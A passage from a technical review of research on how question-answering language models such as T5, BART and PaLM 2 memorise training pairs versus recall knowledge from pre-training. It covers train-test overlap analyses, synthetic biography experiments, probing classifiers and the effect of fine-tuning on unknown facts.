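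The copying method also does well outside question answering. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, applied it to eleven datasets, most of them for text classification. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, copying the topic of the most similar training article was right 89.8% of the time, against 95.5% for a fine-tuned model. On WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles that crowdworkers wrote under tight constraints, copying scored 51.8%, barely better than guessing. Copying one of four news topics correctly is much easier than copying the right answer to a factual question, so the AG News score is weak evidence of exact repeats. But Kambhatla and colleagues found that naturally collected datasets generally have more overlap between training and test data than constructed ones.

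That suggests the overlap in Natural Questions is an ordinary result of splitting real searches at random, and a search engine would benefit from a model that answers repeated questions well. The overlap is a problem when researchers use the total score to measure how much a model learned in pre-training.

Lewis and colleagues put the average gap between repeated and non-repeated questions at 63 points in the abstract of their preprint and 61 in the published abstract. Both figures seem to include the copying systems, which can't score above zero on no-overlap questions. In the preprint's results, the gap between question overlap and no overlap averages about 60 points with the copying systems and about 56 without them.

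### How much of the total comes from repeated questions

The total score is the average of the three group scores, weighted by the size of each group. In Natural Questions, 32.5% of the test questions are repeats. Another 31.1% have answer overlap only (63.6 minus 32.5), and the remaining 36.4% have no overlap. For T5 this gives:

$$0.325 \times 77.2 + 0.311 \times 22.2 + 0.364 \times 9.4 \approx 25.1 + 6.9 + 3.4 = 35.4$$

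The same calculation for the other systems, with rounding to a tenth of a point, gives:

| System | Points from question overlap | Points from answer overlap only | Points from no overlap | Sum | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B with SSM | 25.1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| BART-large | 22.0 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 25.4 | 26.5 |
| FiD | 23.2 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Copying, dense | 22.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 26.7 |

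Repeated questions account for about 25 of T5's 36 points and 22 of BART's 26. These figures are approximate, because the share of repeated questions comes from a sample of 1,000, and the sums all fall one or two points short of the actual scores. They are still close enough to show that FiD's lead over T5 comes from new questions, which give it about 17 more points than T5, while repeated questions give it about two fewer.

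T5 would presumably have answered some of the repeated questions even without training on their duplicates, so not all 25 points should be attributed to memorised pairs. If it had answered 22.2% of them correctly, as it does with new questions that have familiar answers, they would have contributed 7 points instead of 25. On that assumption, seeing the questions in advance added about 18 points, or half of T5's total score. The true figure may well be lower, because a question that appears several times in a sample of searches is likely to be about something well known.

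On WebQuestions, T5 owes about half of its points to repeated questions (22.6 out of 45.4), while BART owes nearly three quarters.

### Familiar parts and unfamiliar names

"Answer overlap only" and "no overlap" classify a new question by its answer. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, looked at the questions themselves. They used software to break each question into parts: the question word, the verb, the names of things with a Wikipedia page, and any other important phrases. If *S*(*q*) is the set of parts in a test question *q*, their three categories are:

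- **Overlap:** a single training question contains every part in *S*(*q*).
- **New combination** (the paper's "comp-gen"): every part in *S*(*q*) occurs somewhere in the training questions, but no single training question contains them all.
- **Unseen entity** ("novel-entity"): *S*(*q*) contains a name that occurs in no training question.

"What is the most popular religion in Sweden" counts as a new combination because one training question asks the same about Ukraine and others mention Sweden. A question about the first female detective at the Pinkerton Detective Agency has an unseen entity because no training question mentions the agency. Four annotators checked the software's results and accepted only close paraphrases as overlap. About 30% of the Natural Questions test set was left out because those questions didn't fit cleanly into any category.

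| System | Overlap (837 questions) | New combination (1,105) | Unseen entity (597) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B with SSM | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART-large | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| FiD | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| RAG | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |

Under this stricter definition, 837 questions, or 23% of the test set, count as overlap, compared with the 32.5% that Lewis and colleagues found. Those questions still account for about 680 of T5's roughly 1,320 correct answers and two thirds of BART's. Some of the questions that Liu and colleagues left out are probably repeats too, because BART must have answered about 22% of them correctly to reach its overall score, far more than for either kind of new question.

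The open-book systems are less accurate on new combinations than on unseen entities, while the reverse is true of T5 and BART. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the open-book systems' difficulty to very common names. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD answered 2.2 million, which is the number of farms. The correct figure, 3.2 million, was in another passage of the same article on American agriculture. A search for an unusual name returns fewer misleading passages. The closed-book models don't retrieve passages, so they avoid this problem, but they are less likely to have learned much about an unusual name.

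Liu and colleagues believe that when T5 lacks the answer to a question, it often gives the answer to a superficially similar training question. They report that 63.2% of T5's answers to new combinations also occur in the training data, as do 53.3% of its answers to questions with unseen entities. The average across the two categories is about 60%. A perfect model would also repeat many training answers, since the shares that Lewis and colleagues measured imply that about 46% of the new questions in Natural Questions have a correct answer that is also a training answer. T5 seems to give training answers about 14 points more often than a perfect model would, a much weaker tendency than the raw percentages suggest.

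### Memorised answers or easier questions

The new questions are almost certainly harder than the repeated ones, in which case the gap in accuracy between them overstates the role of memorising. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries, whole numbers and public figures, should be scarcer in the no-overlap group. Their random sample of no-overlap answers from Natural Questions includes Hermann Ebbinghaus, an early psychologist of memory, and "1,020 – 1,080 kg", which any model would struggle to reproduce exactly. Their sample of overlapping answers includes "8" and "the 1830s".

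The open-book systems show the same pattern. FiD's score drops from 71.3 on repeated questions to 34.5 on questions with no overlap, and DPR's drops from 69.4 to 19.3. Finding the right text is part of the problem. Liu and colleagues report that DPR's first 20 search results include a passage containing the answer for 89.5% of overlap questions but only about 75% of new ones.

They also ran a test on FiD that removes this problem. They gave it one passage that contained the answer and filled the other places with random passages:

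| What FiD received | Overlap | New combination | Unseen entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passages it retrieved | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| One correct passage, the rest random | 74.3 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Only random passages | 5.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Even with the right passage, FiD scores 20 to 28 points lower on new questions than on repeated ones. Memorised answers are probably not the main reason, because FiD answers only 5.1% of the repeated questions when it is given random passages. The new questions must be harder in some other way, for example because they are ambiguous or their reference answers have an unusual form.

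FiD's scores with the correct passage give a rough idea of how much of T5's drop comes from harder questions. Compared with its score on overlap questions, FiD scores 62% as high on new combinations and 73% as high on unseen entities. If T5's scores fell by the same proportions, they would be about 51 and 59. They are actually 17.5 and 12.6, so most of the drop needs another explanation.

T5 may have memorised the repeated pairs in fine-tuning, or the facts behind the new questions may be rarer in its pre-training text. Giving FiD the right passage doesn't show which, since FiD then doesn't need to have learned the fact. The clearest evidence for memorising is T5's drop from 77.2 on repeated questions to 22.2 on new questions with familiar answers. The answers in both groups occur in the training set, so the drop can't be due to obscure answers. FiD loses only 23 points between the same two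 groups. But a familiar answer can still belong to an obscure fact, and repeated questions tend to be about popular subjects. A better test would be to remove the duplicates from the training set, fine-tune T5 again and see how many of the repeated questions it still answers. Neither Lewis and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested memorising by changing the evidence. They fine-tuned T5 on Natural Questions with a retrieved passage for each question. They then took test questions that the model answered correctly and replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same type. For the question of who the US fought in World War I, the altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan, and the model still answered Germany. The researchers summarised such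 results in a memorisation ratio, where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and *p*ₛ the share on which it gives the substitute:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The model trained on Natural Questions kept to the original answer up to 20% of the time. It did this most often for questions that were in the training set or similar to those in it, and less often when the answer was absent from the training set. The rate rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. The model had answered all the questions correctly from the original passage, so the difference is unlikely to be simply because some questions were harder to understand. The difference is consistent with fine-tuning having stored the training answers, but the facts that occur often in training questions are probably also the ones T5 knew best beforehand.

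### Answers that must come from pre-training

T5 scored 22.0 on the no-overlap questions in WebQuestions, whose answers never occur as answers in the training set. This score is hard to explain without knowledge from pre-training. T5 also trained on the development questions, but they made up only about a tenth of its data and could account for at most a small part of the score. BART, fine-tuned on nearly the same question-answer pairs, scored 1.6. T5 did about as well on these questions as the open-book systems RAG and DPR, which scored 21.1 and 22.2.

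T5 probably does better on the no-overlap questions in WebQuestions than on those in Natural Questions because WebQuestions has fewer than 4,000 training pairs, compared with 79,000 in Natural Questions. Many well-known answers therefore never occur in its training set. A random sample of the no-overlap answers includes Queen Victoria and Paddington. Liu and colleagues similarly note that many names in WebQuestions questions count as unseen although they are quite common. T5 scores 25.8 on their unseen-entity questions from WebQuestions and 12.6 on those from Natural Questions. The no-overlap questions in WebQuestions thus often involve familiar facts that happened not to come up in fine-tuning, while those in Natural Questions more often involve obscure ones.

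Longpre and colleagues also found some recall of this kind. T5 sometimes gave the original answer even though the altered passage no longer contained it and it had never appeared as an answer in the training set. The model most likely learned it from pre-training text.

T5's advantage over BART seems to come mainly from new questions. T5 leads by 10 points on Natural Questions, with about 3 points coming from repeated questions. The other 7 come in roughly equal parts from new questions with familiar answers and from questions with no overlap. T5 is 27 times larger than this BART model and had the extra round of salient span masking, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and better pre-training.

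## Teaching a model chosen text and then asking about it

When T5 gets a new question wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to produce it when asked. Benchmark scores don't show which happened, because nobody knows which facts the model took in from hundreds of gigabytes of web text. Researchers can tell the two failures apart by training a model on passages they choose, checking that it can complete those passages, and then asking it questions about them. A model has encoded a fact if it can complete a statement of the fact in a context like the one it learned from, and it recalls the fact if it gives it in answer to a question.

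### BART and the SQuAD passages

*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, by Wang, Liu and Zhang, reports an experiment of this kind. They used SQuAD because each question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. With QA fine-tuning alone, on SQuAD's 86,396 training pairs, BART-large scored only 1.5%. In a separate run, they trained BART on all the passages, including those for the test questions, before QA fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 1.8%, or about nine more correct answers out of 2,930.

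BART answered only 83 of the development and test questions correctly, and 77 of those answers also appeared among the training answers, even though just 24% of SQuAD's test answers do.

The 1.8% could still mean either that BART failed to store the passages or that it couldn't use them. Wang, Liu and Zhang therefore tested storage directly, with a task they call reciting. They had trained BART on the passages by masking 30% of the tokens at random, as in its pre-training. For the reciting test, they masked only the words that answer SQuAD questions. In a passage about the British broadcaster BSkyB, for example, the masks cover "BSkyB", "2014" and "Sky UK Limited". A restored answer counts only if BART also gets the words after it right, up to the next mask or for ten tokens.

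| Passages taught | Reciting before passage training | Reciting after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| 160 | 5.2% | 72.6% |
| 547 | 3.6% | 66.3% |
| 1,094 | 3.2% | 34.3% |
| 6,020 | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| All, about 20,000 | 2.2% | 2.7% |

So BART had stored almost none of the full collection, and its failure on the questions is not evidence about its ability to recall. When trained on a few hundred passages or fewer, it encoded most of the answers, so the researchers could test whether it could use them.

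### Questions about passages that BART can recite

For the three smallest sets, Wang, Liu and Zhang fine-tuned BART on questions about some of the passages and tested it on questions about others. In the 160-passage set, the training questions covered 128 passages and the test questions covered 16, and BART had already been trained on all of them. These are the verdicts of human markers, who accepted answers such as "10th" for "10th century":

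| Passages taught | Test questions | Reciting | Correct answers without passage training | Correct answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 87.3% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| 160 | 93 | 72.6% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| 547 | 306 | 66.3% | 4.9% | 6.9% |

The human-judged figure for the largest set is 6.9%. The paper's text at one point gives 6.7%, but that is the F1 score, which measures shared words.

Passage training raised the number of correct answers from four to six on the 160-passage set and from 15 to 21 on the largest set. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the two larger sets show no clear sign that learning the passages helped BART answer questions about them. The smallest set does show a gain, but it consists of three questions.

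Reciting is easier than answering, because the model sees the rest of the passage and only has to fill the gaps. BART's 72.6% for reciting therefore shows that those answers were in its parameters in some form, but not that it knew them in the everyday sense. A question was usually not enough for BART to produce them. When asked what Southern California is often abbreviated as, BART answered "Southern California", although it had been trained on a sentence that gives the abbreviation SoCal. GPT-2, an earlier relative of GPT-3, did worse in the same test, scoring 0%, 1.1% and 1.0% by exact match on the three sets, against 10.0%, 3.2% and 2.3% for BART.

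### Whether fine-tuning erased the passages

QA fine-tuning came between the reciting test and the questions, so it might have destroyed what BART had stored. To check, the researchers repeated the reciting test after QA fine-tuning. They also trained a version of BART with special markers around every passage and every question to distinguish the two.

| Passages taught | Before QA fine-tuning | After | With markers, before | With markers, after |
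|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3% | 2.8% | 85.5% | 5.7% |
| 160 | 72.6% | 10.9% | 79.6% | 51.4% |
| 547 | 66.3% | 2.4% | 59.5% | 16.2% |

Without markers, reciting collapses in all three sets. Wang, Liu and Zhang suggest that fine-tuning may have damaged the stored facts or changed what BART writes when it is given any input. A model that has just been trained to give answers of a few words could easily stop restoring whole paragraphs, even if it still stores them. The markers contain no facts, yet with them BART keeps about two thirds of its reciting ability on the 160-passage set, which suggests that much of the loss there comes from the change in output. In the other two sets, most of the loss remains even with markers, so fine-tuning probably damaged some of the stored facts too.

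The version with markers also gives the clearest evidence in the study that BART had stored facts it couldn't recall. After QA fine-tuning on the 160-passage set, it could still restore 51.4% of the masked answers but answered only 10 of the 93 questions correctly, a gap that erasure can't explain.

### Writing out the passage before the answer

If BART can complete a passage but can't answer a question about it, one remedy is to have it write the passage first. Wang, Liu and Zhang still gave BART only the question as input, but fine-tuned it to write the relevant passage, then a separator, then the answer.

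Human-judged accuracy rose from 6.5% (6 correct answers) to 20.4% (19) on the 160-passage set, from 6.9% to 11.8% on the 547-passage set, and from three correct answers to four on the smallest set. Also adding the markers raised accuracy to 22.6% on the 160-passage set and 12.7% on the 547-passage set. For the question about Southern California, BART now wrote a fragment of the passage containing the abbreviation, then answered "SoCal".

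The method probably works because the decoder uses the words it has already written. Once it has begun the passage, its context resembles the one in which it learned the fact, so the next words are easy to predict. That may not be the whole reason, since two of the four published outputs give the answer with no passage before it. Training on long targets may also damage the stored passages less than training on short targets does.

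Roughly four in five answers on the 160-passage set were still wrong. All these results come from one 400-million-parameter model, and the test sets are small, so only the larger differences deserve much trust.

A newer and larger model shows a similar pattern. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, taught SQuAD passages to Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, and then asked the questions without the passages. Qwen could already answer questions, so they didn't need QA fine-tuning. They taught either a single passage at a time or 200 together:

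| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and Qwen's own list of what follows from it | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Qwen's lists, after it was trained to write more useful ones | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone made almost no difference. Training on restatements and simple inferences that Qwen wrote from the passage added 7 to 14 points. The starting score was 32.7%, so many SQuAD questions can be answered without their passages, and badly posed questions alone can't explain BART's 1.5%.

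### A hundred thousand invented people

The gains from restated text suggest that recall depends on how a fact is worded in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with made-up facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about fifty templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", then refers to her as "she" while describing her home town, studies and job.

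They trained a small GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from scratch on these biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as which university Anya Briar Forger attended, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had trained on the biographies of the people in the test, but not on any questions about them.

With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, it answered nearly all the training questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about the held-out people was 9.7%.

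Even that figure overstates the model's performance. Accuracy on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, was 33%, which alone adds 5.5 points to the six-question average. Because 13.7% of the invented people work in New York, a model could gain a further 2.3 points by always giving that as the city of work.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a bigger model and longer training didn't help, even with 682 million parameters (nearly 7,000 for each person) and 1,350 passes through the biographies. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which makes only small, restricted changes to the parameters, improved accuracy only slightly. This makes erasure an unlikely explanation here, whereas the BART experiment couldn't show whether it was. The 124-million-parameter model memorized 100,000 biographies almost perfectly, which also suggests that BART, at three times the size, failed to learn 6,020 passages because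 of how it was trained, not because it was too small.

What did help was varying the biographies:

| Biographies in pre-training | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One each, sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One each, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five each, reworded, same order | 41% |
| Five each, same sentences, different orders | 70% |
| Five each, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

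Allen-Zhu and Li kept the model and training settings the same, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement. The model has to be trained on the same facts about each person in several forms. The 4.4% result shows that a varied collection isn't enough if each person appears in only one version.

Putting question-answer pairs into pre-training also worked. When the model trained on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people at the same time, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. With more natural biographies, written by the language model Llama, it answered 77.7%. These runs used about four question-answer entries for every biography, far more than ordinary pre-training text contains. The model first memorised the answers for the people it had questions about, then learned their biographies,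 and only later began to answer questions about everyone else, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to a student studying to pass the test.

Not every person needs five biographies, either. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, whom they call celebrities, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each in random order, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With the Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Apparently the model learned from the celebrities how to store facts about a person, and applied this to the original people. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the varied examples have to resemble the unvaried ones.

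This complicates the comparison with BART. BART mostly couldn't recall single passages about other subjects, even though its pre-training text described many well-known subjects in many ways, which should have helped if it worked like the celebrity biographies. But SQuAD passages are less uniform than biographies, and BART learned them after pre-training, whereas the biography model learned the celebrities and the other people together.

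### Facts that the model can read off the name

To find out why varied text helps, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's internal states before any fine-tuning. At each token, a transformer computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. They froze the model and trained a simple classifier to predict a fact, such as the employer, from the hidden state *h* at a chosen point in the biography:

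$$p(\text{employer} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training changes only *W*, *b* and a small adjustment to the model's input layer. Because the classifier is simple, it can succeed only if the hidden state already encodes the employer in a form that is easy to extract.

With one biography per person, the classifier could name the employer only about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had evidently linked the employer to all the text before it. In effect, it had learned that the person born on a certain date who studied a certain subject at a certain university works at Meta. That is enough to recite the biography, but not to answer a question that gives only the person's name.

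With five reworded and reordered biographies, the classifier was nearly perfect on all six facts at the first point tested, before any of the facts had appeared. When the order of the facts varies, the name is the only clue that always comes before the employer. In a further test, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only the name. A classifier's accuracy at reading off the facts was then closely correlated with the fine-tuned model's accuracy at answering questions.

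This account fits the BART results. BART learned each passage in one wording and could complete it when given the surrounding words, as in reciting. Writing the passage before the answer would help because it supplies those words again. But this is an inference from one experiment to the other, since nobody has run the same classifiers on BART.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) reports related results for small models trained on artificial text. Too little variety in the wording could severely harm recall in a new wording. Parameter settings that would have handled both the original and new wordings always existed, but training didn't reach them. Retraining only the final layer on varied text didn't repair the damage. But variety also slowed the learning of facts in their original wording, and a moderate amount worked best when training time was short.

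Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested real models in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took relations that the models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the models on the labels of some places, presented as emblems in a made-up novel, and asked for the labels of others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can give "crab" for Munich only by using its knowledge that both cities are in Europe.

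Across 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, success on the held-out places correlated with how accurately a linear classifier could read the original fact from the name before fine-tuning. The correlation within each model was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model completed sentences like "Paris is located in", how common the names were in pre-training text, and the numbers of answers and training examples. Mehri and Schütze didn't change how the models stored the facts, so their evidence on cause is weaker than that from the biography experiments. But their results make it less likely that the pattern is limited to invented people and tiny models.

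### Longer documents

Real knowledge is seldom as tidy as six facts about a person. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, taught OLMo-2 models 36 documents published after the models' training data ended: computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They compared repeating the originals, adding nine paraphrases of each, and retelling the contents as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers. Every condition used the same amount of text. The scores below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents:

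| Training text | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3% |
| The originals, repeated | 37.2% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% |
| Originals, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% |
| Retellings only | 42.3% |

The gains are small compared with those for the biographies, and the paraphrases added almost nothing. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases help only when the model trains on small batches, and they offer this as a reason earlier studies disagree about them. The retellings contained the exact wording of the answers less often than the originals did, yet the model did best on multiple choice when trained only on the retellings.

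The model did worse at completing sentences taken nearly word for word from the documents, giving the correct ending a lower probability than it did after training on the originals. So one training text most improved its answers to questions, and another best taught it to complete the original sentences. The same split between encoding and recall appeared with BART and the biographies.

### Models trained by filling gaps

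The biography model learned by predicting the next word, whereas T5 and BART learned by restoring missing text. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a BERT-like model, which predicts masked words from the words on both sides. It answered questions about birth dates and fields of study fairly well but did poorly on the other facts, even when Allen-Zhu and Li trained it on varied biographies and gave it the number of tokens in the answer.

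They attribute this to the masking. Each word had a 15% chance of being chosen, so when the model had to restore "Bellevue" it could usually see "WA" beside it, and learned to rely on that instead of on the person's name. It couldn't use this shortcut for birth dates, whose day, month and year don't predict one another, or for the many fields of study that are a single word.

This problem should be smaller for T5 because its masks cover short runs of tokens and so often hide a whole name, which salient span masking is designed to do. This may help explain why salient span masking improved T5's results on TriviaQA, if Allen-Zhu and Li are right about the cause. No one has tested this with their biographies.

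Two later studies suggest that training a model to fill gaps in text can be a good way to teach it facts. In *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) taught models new facts from the "Did you know" column on Wikipedia's front page, for example that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a woman's point of view. They then asked which song this was. On such direct questions, the accuracy of models that predict the next word was 23% lower than that of T5-type models, even though the T5-type models were much smaller, with under a billion parameters. Part of T5's advantage may come from the form of the test, because each question it was given ended with a mask to fill, as in its training.

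In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could already answer questions on 100 invented biographies like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used. They scored each answer by the share of the reference answer's words it contained. After ordinary training on one version of each biography, the model scored 12.1%. With five rewordings of each biography, it scored 96.2%. It scored 97.1% without rewordings when they gave it each biography with between 5% and 95% of the tokens masked and trained it to write out the full text. When they replaced the masked biography with random tokens, the advantage disappeared.

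Heavy masking leaves few clues in the text, so the model must learn to predict the rest of a biography from almost any part of it. This would have the same effect as rewording and reordering. Pan and colleagues also note that the earlier study always masked the same low share of words for its BERT-like model.

Their method is similar to the one Wang, Liu and Zhang used to teach BART its passages, yet BART recalled very little. BART also had to write out a whole passage from a masked copy. But it always had 30% of the tokens masked, it was twenty times smaller than Llama, and it needed QA fine-tuning afterwards, which made it worse at reciting the passages. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

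### Learning to use stored facts

In the best case, QA fine-tuning on some people lets a model answer questions about all the others. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on artificial data to study how this can happen. The data had 256 subjects with eight attributes each, like a landmark's country, year of construction and style. In pre-training, each attribute followed the subject's name and 80 filler tokens, whose pattern indicated which attribute was coming, much as "is located in" indicates that a place will follow.

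The next test used lists of pairs with no filler. A real-world equivalent would be "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon", where the model should add "Greece". After pre-training, the model completed the original sequences well but scored close to zero on the lists. After fine-tuning on lists that used half of the subjects, it did well on the other half. Fine-tuning on sequences that kept one to five filler tokens also worked, so the training format didn't have to match the test exactly.

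For a simpler model with a single layer, Vasudeva and colleagues worked out a set of parameters that solves the task. One part of the network finds all the attributes of the requested type, and another finds all the attributes of the subject. The model adds the two together, so that each possible answer *v* gets the score:

$$\mathrm{score}(v) = \mathbf{1}[v \text{ is of the requested type}] + \mathbf{1}[v \text{ belongs to the subject}] - 1$$

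For the Parthenon's country, "Greece" scores 1. "Italy" scores 0 because it is a country but belongs to the wrong subject. The year the Parthenon was built also scores 0, and the year the Colosseum was built scores −1.

Fine-tuning has to change how the model works out the requested type, because the filler that used to indicate it is gone. The links between subjects and their attributes can stay the same. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one or two update steps for each part of the network are enough. This fits T5's accuracy levelling off after a few hundred steps of QA fine-tuning, although the proof is about lists of pairs, which differ from questions in English.

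In this pre-training data, the subject's name came directly before each filler-and-attribute sequence, the attributes appeared in random order, and the filler was new every time. This is the kind of variety that made the invented people's biographies usable, so the result only appears to conflict with the 9.7% that Allen-Zhu and Li found for single biographies.

All of these experiments test a fairly easy kind of new question, one whose answer already appeared in fine-tuning as the answer to another question. The invented people share 200 birth cities, 300 universities and 263 employers, so with 50,000 people in the fine-tuning half, almost all of these answers for held-out people are also training answers. Under the classification used by Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, such questions have answer overlap only. Mehri and Schütze also ensured that each label occurred at least four times in fine-tuning,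 and the proof by Vasudeva and colleagues assumes that fine-tuning includes every possible attribute. On Natural Questions, T5 did more than twice as well on questions of this kind as on questions whose answers were also new.

Birth dates are the exception. With 67,200 possible dates, only about 52% of the held-out people share a birth date with someone in the fine-tuning half. The model averaged 96.6% over six facts, so it must have scored at least 79.6% on birth dates, even if it was perfect on the other five. It must therefore have given the right date for more than half of the people whose date had never been a training answer, although it had seen every day, month and year separately.

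## Fine-tuning on facts the model already knows and facts it does not

In the biography experiments, the model had already trained on every fact that came up in fine-tuning, but real question-answer pairs mix facts the model learned in pre-training with facts that are new to it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, separated the two kinds and found that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to give out facts it already has. The model can also memorise new facts, but only slowly, and as it does so it begins to fail on questions it could answer before.

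### Sorting questions by what the model can already answer

The study used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized language model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns facts from the database Wikidata into questions with fixed templates, such as "Where was [name] born?" For each question, Gekhman and colleagues wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples of the same kind of question. With each prompt they collected the greedy answer and 16 sampled answers. In sampling, the model picks each token at random, favouring the probable ones, so an answer that is only its second or third choice can still turn up. The 170 answers place the question in one of four categories:

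| Category | Correct greedy answers, of 10 | Correct sampled answers, of 160 | Example | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 10 | any number | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | at least 1 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County |

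For Toledo District, in Belize, the model's greedy answer was Belmopan, the country's capital, with some prompts and the correct Punta Gorda with others, so the question is MaybeKnown. For Benedict, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. "Known" covers the first three categories.

The sorting relies on exact match, which rejects some correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong. A more basic limitation is that "Unknown" means only that the model never gave the correct answer in 170 attempts. The fact may be missing from its parameters, or the model may have encoded it but be unable to recall it, as happened with the passages BART could complete but not use.

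### What happens as the model learns the Unknown pairs

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 pairs, varying the share of Unknown pairs. They trained for 50 passes through the data, by which time the model answered every training question correctly. It learned the Known pairs much faster than the Unknown ones. Accuracy on the development set peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the Known pairs but few of the Unknown ones, and then declined as it learned the rest.

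A linear regression over checkpoints from all the training sets gives the size of the effect on test accuracy, in percent:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{N}$$

*N* is the total number of training pairs, and the other two terms count the Known and Unknown pairs that the model has fitted so far. Suppose half the pairs are Known and half Unknown, and the model has fitted nine tenths of the Known pairs and one tenth of the Unknown pairs. The two fractions are then 0.45 and 0.05, and the formula gives 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4, or 39.8%. Once the model has fitted everything, both fractions are 0.5 and the formula gives 36.4%. The actual scores for this mixture were 43.0% at the best checkpoint and 38.8% after 50 passes. The formula underestimates both scores by two or three points, but the decline it predicts is roughly the right size.

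A regression like this alone can't show that the Unknown pairs cause the decline, because a model that trains for longer also fits more of them. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained on the same sets without the Unknown pairs. Removing them made almost no difference at the best checkpoint, so Unknown pairs seem harmless until the model fits them. After 50 passes, the models trained only on the Known pairs did better, and their accuracy had barely fallen from its peak, so long training alone did not cause the decline.

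Memorising unfamiliar answers also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that never appeared in fine-tuning. A model that had memorised such answers to "Where is [name] located?" became worse at answering "Who founded [name]?" Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on these other kinds of question, compared with up to 14 on the kinds used in fine-tuning.

### Where the correct answers come from

With the natural mixture of categories and training stopped at the best checkpoint, the model answered 43.5% of the test questions correctly. Multiplying each category's accuracy by its share of the test set gives the number of points it contributes:

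| Category | Share of test questions | Accuracy | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 23.5% | 98.0% | 23.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 25.8% | 67.6% | 17.4 |
| WeaklyKnown | 17.7% | 14.1% | 2.5 |
| Unknown | 33.0% | 1.8% | 0.6 |

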